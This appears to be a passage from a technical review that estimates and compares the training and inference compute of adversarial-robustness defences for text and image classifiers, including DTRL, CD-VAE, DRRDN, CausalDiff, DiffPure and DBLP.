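Zhao and Mao list five epochs of training for SNLI, or 2.75 million training passes. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so training takes the equivalent of about 8.3 million forward passes. A decoder that doubled the training compute would add another 8.3 million. For a single training run, generating the adversarial texts therefore takes almost three times as much compute as adding such a decoder. The two would take equal compute at 15 queries per attack, and ranking the words of an average 11-word SNLI sentence alone takes about 11 queries. The estimate leaves out TextFooler's checks of each substitution for part of speech and similarity of meaning.

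The comparison changes when a team trains the model repeatedly, because it can reuse the same adversarial texts but must train the decoder again in every run. If the decoder doubles the training compute, the saving is gone by the third run. With the recurrent decoder in the table, the saving lasts for about eight runs.

Zhao and Mao could probably have generated far fewer examples. The best DTRL model for SNLI trained for 3,000 steps, with 64 texts per step for the part that learns to recognise attacks, or 192,000 texts in total. Even if all of these had been adversarial and none had repeated, training would have used only 38% of the examples they generated. For SST-2, with 400 steps and 110,573 generated examples, the figure is 23%. MR is small enough that training could have gone through its data more than once.

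### Batch sizes and competing losses

DTRL's discriminator works badly on small batches because they offer few different shuffled pairs of codes, which makes its estimate of shared information noisy. But the batches that worked were not large by ordinary standards. DTRL lists sizes from 16 to 96 and used 64 on all three data sets, with a single graphics processor. CausalDiff, which also penalises shared information, used batches of 128. DTRL needs sufficiently large batches even though it has no decoder, because the requirement comes from keeping two codes independent.

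Tuning is a stronger argument against reconstruction. Zhao and Mao report that the loss of DisenIB's text decoder behaves very differently from a classification loss, which made the two hard to balance. They considered five weights for the reconstruction term and five for the term that estimates shared information, or 25 combinations. Four batch sizes and three learning rates would raise this to 300. They do not say whether they tried every combination, but running even the 25 weight settings would take far more compute than the decoder adds to any one run. DTRL adds its losses together without weights.

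By the estimate above, one run with the recurrent decoder on SNLI takes the equivalent of about 11 million forward passes. Twenty-five runs take about 275 million, compared with 22 million for generating the adversarial texts. If generative training takes too much compute for text, these repeated runs are the most plausible reason. Fewer runs would be needed if someone found weights that worked across data sets, or a way to set them during training.

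Image defences also need their loss weights tuned. Kaiwen Yang and colleagues plotted CD-VAE's results on CIFAR-10 for six values of γ, the weight on its classification loss, from 0.0002 to 20. The defence needed a different value from the one that best balanced classification and reconstruction, and yet another for photographs from ImageNet. Six full training runs of 300 epochs total 1,800 epochs, but Yang and colleagues note that training converges within a few epochs, so a team could compare the settings in much shorter runs.

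CausalDiff has four weights to set, but its two-stage training reduces the compute needed to tune them. The first 1,440 of its 2,000 epochs use only the denoising error, so one pre-trained model could be the starting point for every setting of the other three weights.

### Adversarial training compared with reconstruction

Adversarial training is the usual alternative to a generative model for images, and Shuo Yang and colleagues built DRRDN on it. On CIFAR-10, each batch needs ten attack steps and at least one network update, for a total of at least 11 gradient passes. Training for 100 epochs therefore takes at least as much computation as 1,100 ordinary epochs.

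The table extends this estimate to the other methods. An epoch-equivalent is one gradient pass for each of the 50,000 training images. The rows with an "if" are based on assumed training lengths.

| Method | Calculation | Epoch-equivalents | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRRDN | 100 epochs × 11 passes | at least 1,100 | WideResNet-28-10 |
| CD-VAE, clean images only | 300 epochs × 1 pass | 300 | WideResNet-28-10 and a small VAE |
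| CD-VAE with a classifier for its reconstructions | 300 + 300, if the second classifier trains as long | 600 | two classifiers and a small VAE |
| CD-VAE, white-box version | 300 + 1,100, if it follows DRRDN's schedule | 1,400 | two classifiers and a small VAE |
| CausalDiff | 2,000 epochs × 1 pass | 2,000 | WideResNet-70-16 and a diffusion model |

DRRDN's figure is a minimum. Shuo Yang and colleagues update the network on both clean and attacked images, and their algorithm lists separate steps for the classifiers, the disentanglers, the shared information and the reconstruction. If each of these four steps ran the encoder again on both kinds of image, the total would be close to 1,800, though an efficient implementation would reuse the encoder's output for some of them.

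DRRDN's decoder, which consists of dense layers, and the networks that separate the codes are both small, so they account for very little of this computation. The attack runs only through the encoder, the class-specific branch and its classifier, so those ten passes take about as much computation as they would in ordinary adversarial training.

Without adversarial training, CD-VAE needs about a quarter as many passes as DRRDN. Its VAE has only a few convolutional layers, so the classifier accounts for most of the computation. The grey-box defence also needs a classifier for the reconstructions, but even if training it took another 300 epochs, the total would be little more than half of DRRDN's. So training a VAE on small photographs does not take much computation compared with the standard defence.

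But Kaiwen Yang and colleagues tested this lower-compute version only against grey-box attacks. Their white-box version adds the VAE to adversarial training instead of replacing it, and every attack step has to pass through the VAE. Comparing the compute needed for the VAE defence and for adversarial training is fair only at the same level of protection.

Larger images increase the compute needed for each training pass. Kaiwen Yang and colleagues trained for 60 epochs on 257,748 images from their 203-class subset of ImageNet. That is about 15 million image passes, almost the same number as on CIFAR-10, but each image has 87 times as many pixels. They also replaced the small VAE with a VQ-VAE. Adversarially training a classifier would require the same increase in pixels per image at every attack step.

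### Training a diffusion model from scratch

CausalDiff takes the most computing of any method in the table, and each of its epochs also takes more, because every pass goes through a diffusion model as well as a large encoder. With batches of 128, its 2,000 epochs are about 780,000 updates. Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on eight GPUs, four A6000s and four 4090s. This is a lot of computing for 50,000 tiny images, but a university laboratory can afford it.

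Because of the computation involved, Zhang and colleagues cut the first stage of CausalDiff's training on CIFAR-100 from 1,440 epochs to 500. They also added 10,000 images that another diffusion model had generated. They attribute CausalDiff's low accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images to too few training samples and a weaker type of diffusion model, but the shorter training could also have contributed.

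CausalDiff lists the need to train from scratch as a limitation and expresses the hope that the causal codes can be added to existing models. DiffPure avoids this problem by using a pre-trained diffusion model as it is. CausalDiff can't do the same because disentangling requires its diffusion model to learn to use the two codes.

### Seconds per image

A decoder used only in training adds no computation afterwards, but purifiers and generative classifiers run their models on every input. The CIFAR-10 times below come from Zhang and colleagues, who averaged over 100 images processed one at a time. The ImageNet times come from Huang and colleagues, who do not name their hardware. OSCP is a 2025 purifier that, like Huang and colleagues' DBLP, uses distillation to reduce the number of denoising steps.

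| Method | Year | Images | Hardware | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, no purifier | – | CIFAR-10 | A6000 / 4090 | 0.011 / 0.007 |
| DiffPure | 2022 | CIFAR-10 | A6000 / 4090 | 2.22 / 2.06 |
| CausalDiff, purification and an ordinary classifier | 2024 | CIFAR-10 | A6000 / 4090 | 0.29 / 0.25 |
| CausalDiff, full method | 2024 | CIFAR-10 | A6000 / 4090 | 4.97 / 4.88 |
| DiffPure | 2022 | ImageNet | not stated | about 53 |
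| GDMP | 2022 | ImageNet | not stated | about 43 |
| OSCP | 2025 | ImageNet | not stated | about 0.8 |
| DBLP | 2025 | ImageNet | not stated | about 0.2 |

On an A6000, DiffPure takes about 200 times as long as the plain classifier, and CausalDiff about 450 times as long. Classifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images one by one would take the classifier less than two minutes and CausalDiff almost 14 hours. Processing images in batches would shorten both times, probably by a larger factor for the classifier.

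CausalDiff spends most of its time inferring its two codes. This search takes ten gradient steps, each of which measures the denoising error at ten noise levels, so it evaluates the diffusion model 100 times. Purification takes five steps with one noise level each. The search should therefore take about 20 times as long as purification, and in the timings it takes 16 to 18 times as long. Zhang and colleagues count each step as a single evaluation, for a total of 16 with the classifier, which greatly understates how much computation the search needs.

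The search added 8.4 points to accuracy under AutoAttack and multiplied the running time by about 17. Using fewer noise levels per step would shorten the running time. Zhang and colleagues already use only a few of the model's noise levels for this reason, and it is unknown how many fewer they could use without losing robustness.

The VAE-based "analysis by synthesis" classifier from 2018 also needs a lot of computation. Labelling one handwritten digit takes 80,000 decodings and 500 gradient steps across the ten classes. The method was usable on MNIST because the networks were small and the images simple, but the computation grows with the number of classes. At the same settings, a thousand ImageNet classes would take eight million decodings per image.

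A careful defender may take a majority vote over ten purified copies of an image, as Kassis and colleagues did with DiffPure. This takes 22 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image, at 2.22 seconds per copy, and would take almost nine minutes for an ImageNet image, at 53 seconds per copy.

Diffusion for text takes much less compute when it works on hidden states. With ten copies and five denoising steps, DiffuseDef adds 50 passes through one Transformer layer to BERT's 12 layers. If the extra layer is as large as one of BERT's, a prediction takes about five times as much compute as usual, compared with hundreds of times as much for the image purifiers.

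### When running costs overtake training costs

Adversarial training is expensive once, while a purifier costs something for every image. A rough estimate shows how soon the second cost exceeds the first. Take a WideResNet-70-16 and suppose that it trains on DRRDN's schedule, with 1,100 gradient passes for each of 50,000 images. A gradient pass costs about three forward passes, or 0.033 seconds on an A6000:

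1,100 × 50,000 × 0.033 ≈ 1.8 million seconds

CausalDiff takes about 4.96 seconds longer per image than the plain classifier. It therefore uses the same amount of computing after about 370,000 images, not counting its own training. A service that handled a million images a day would reach that number in nine hours, while someone who classifies a few hundred medical scans a week would take decades. Training in batches is faster than these single-image times suggest, so the crossover would come even earlier.

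Delay can matter more than total computation. Huang and colleagues give self-driving cars as a reason to make purification faster, and describe DBLP's 0.2 seconds per image as suitable for real-time use. At five images a second, a camera that delivers 30 frames a second would need six copies of the purifier running in parallel, and each frame would still arrive 0.2 seconds late. Extra denoising steps make DBLP slightly more accurate but considerably slower.

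Slow defences also take a lot of computing to test. The attack that Lee and Kim recommend, with 200 steps and 20 purifications per step, takes 4,000 purifications per image. At 2.22 seconds each, DiffPure would need about two and a half hours per image, or 53 days for a sample of 512 images on one A6000. The backward passes would add more time. Processing images in batches and using Lee and Kim's shorter surrogate process greatly reduce the time, but the full attack remains hard to run. This gives slow defences an undeserved advantage, because researchers with limited computing will tend to use weaker attacks on them.

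### Sharing a pre-trained model

In 2022, when Zhao and Mao wrote, a team that wanted a generative model for its own data often had to train one. In 2026, it can usually start from a model that someone else has paid to train. DBLP, for example, adapts Stable Diffusion v1.5 in 20,000 steps of four images each, or 80,000 images. It reduces training time and memory use with LoRA, a technique that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

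Making adversarial examples probably takes most of the computation in this adaptation. Huang and colleagues use 100-step PGD against a ResNet-50 classifier, so 80,000 images require eight million gradient passes, about as many as six epochs of ordinary training on the standard ImageNet set of 1.28 million images. This is modest for ImageNet, where a single epoch of adversarial training with ten attack steps would require more.

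The resulting purifier can be used with more than one classifier, though not equally well. Under a diffusion-based attack, DBLP's robust accuracy was 63.0% with the ResNet-50 used in its training and 38.2% with a vision transformer. DiffPure, which was not trained against any classifier, dropped even more, from 53.8% to 16.6%, so the choice of training classifier can't fully explain the gap between the two classifiers.

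A borrowed model also has to suit the data. Chen and Lu object that a well-trained diffusion model is often unavailable for a particular data set, and that training one from scratch is expensive, especially when the data are few or varied. They tested DiffPure with diffusion models trained on a similar data set instead. Its accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images fell from 89.45% to 69.00% with a model trained on CIFAR-100, and its accuracy on attacked CIFAR-100 images fell from 61.19% to 40.00% with a model trained on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy rose in both cases, almost to the level of the undefended classifier, so the mismatched model may have been changing the images less.

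Their own purifier, MAEP, transferred better. Trained only on CIFAR-10's small images, it kept 70.62% accuracy on attacked ImageNet photographs, slightly above the 67.11% reported for a DiffPure model trained on ImageNet, though none of these attacks were adapted to the purifier. A purifier that could learn from small images and work on large ones would greatly reduce training.

Text has benefited at least as much from shared models, and both Optimus and LaDiR are built on them. Freezing the decoder, as LaDiR does, saves the memory needed to update it, but training still has to pass gradients through the decoder to reach the encoder. A frozen decoder much larger than BERT can therefore use more compute per step than the small recurrent decoder in the estimate above.

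A generative model can be used only during training, so that it adds no computation when the classifier runs. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses diffusion models to supply extra images for adversarial training, and also trains the classifier to align its internal representation with those of the diffusion models. On CIFAR-10, the alignment improved both clean and robust accuracy.

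Training with both diffusion-generated images and alignment also made the classifier's representation easier to disentangle. Sparse autoencoders, networks designed to express a representation through a few active features at a time, reconstructed it more accurately after this training. Earlier work had found that adversarial training alone has a similar effect, which grows with the perturbation budget. Here the disentangling accompanies robust training, and the classifier doesn't have to infer a separate code. The diffusion model isn't needed once training ends, so a WideResNet-70-16 trained this way would still classify a CIFAR-10 image in about 0.01 seconds on an A6000.
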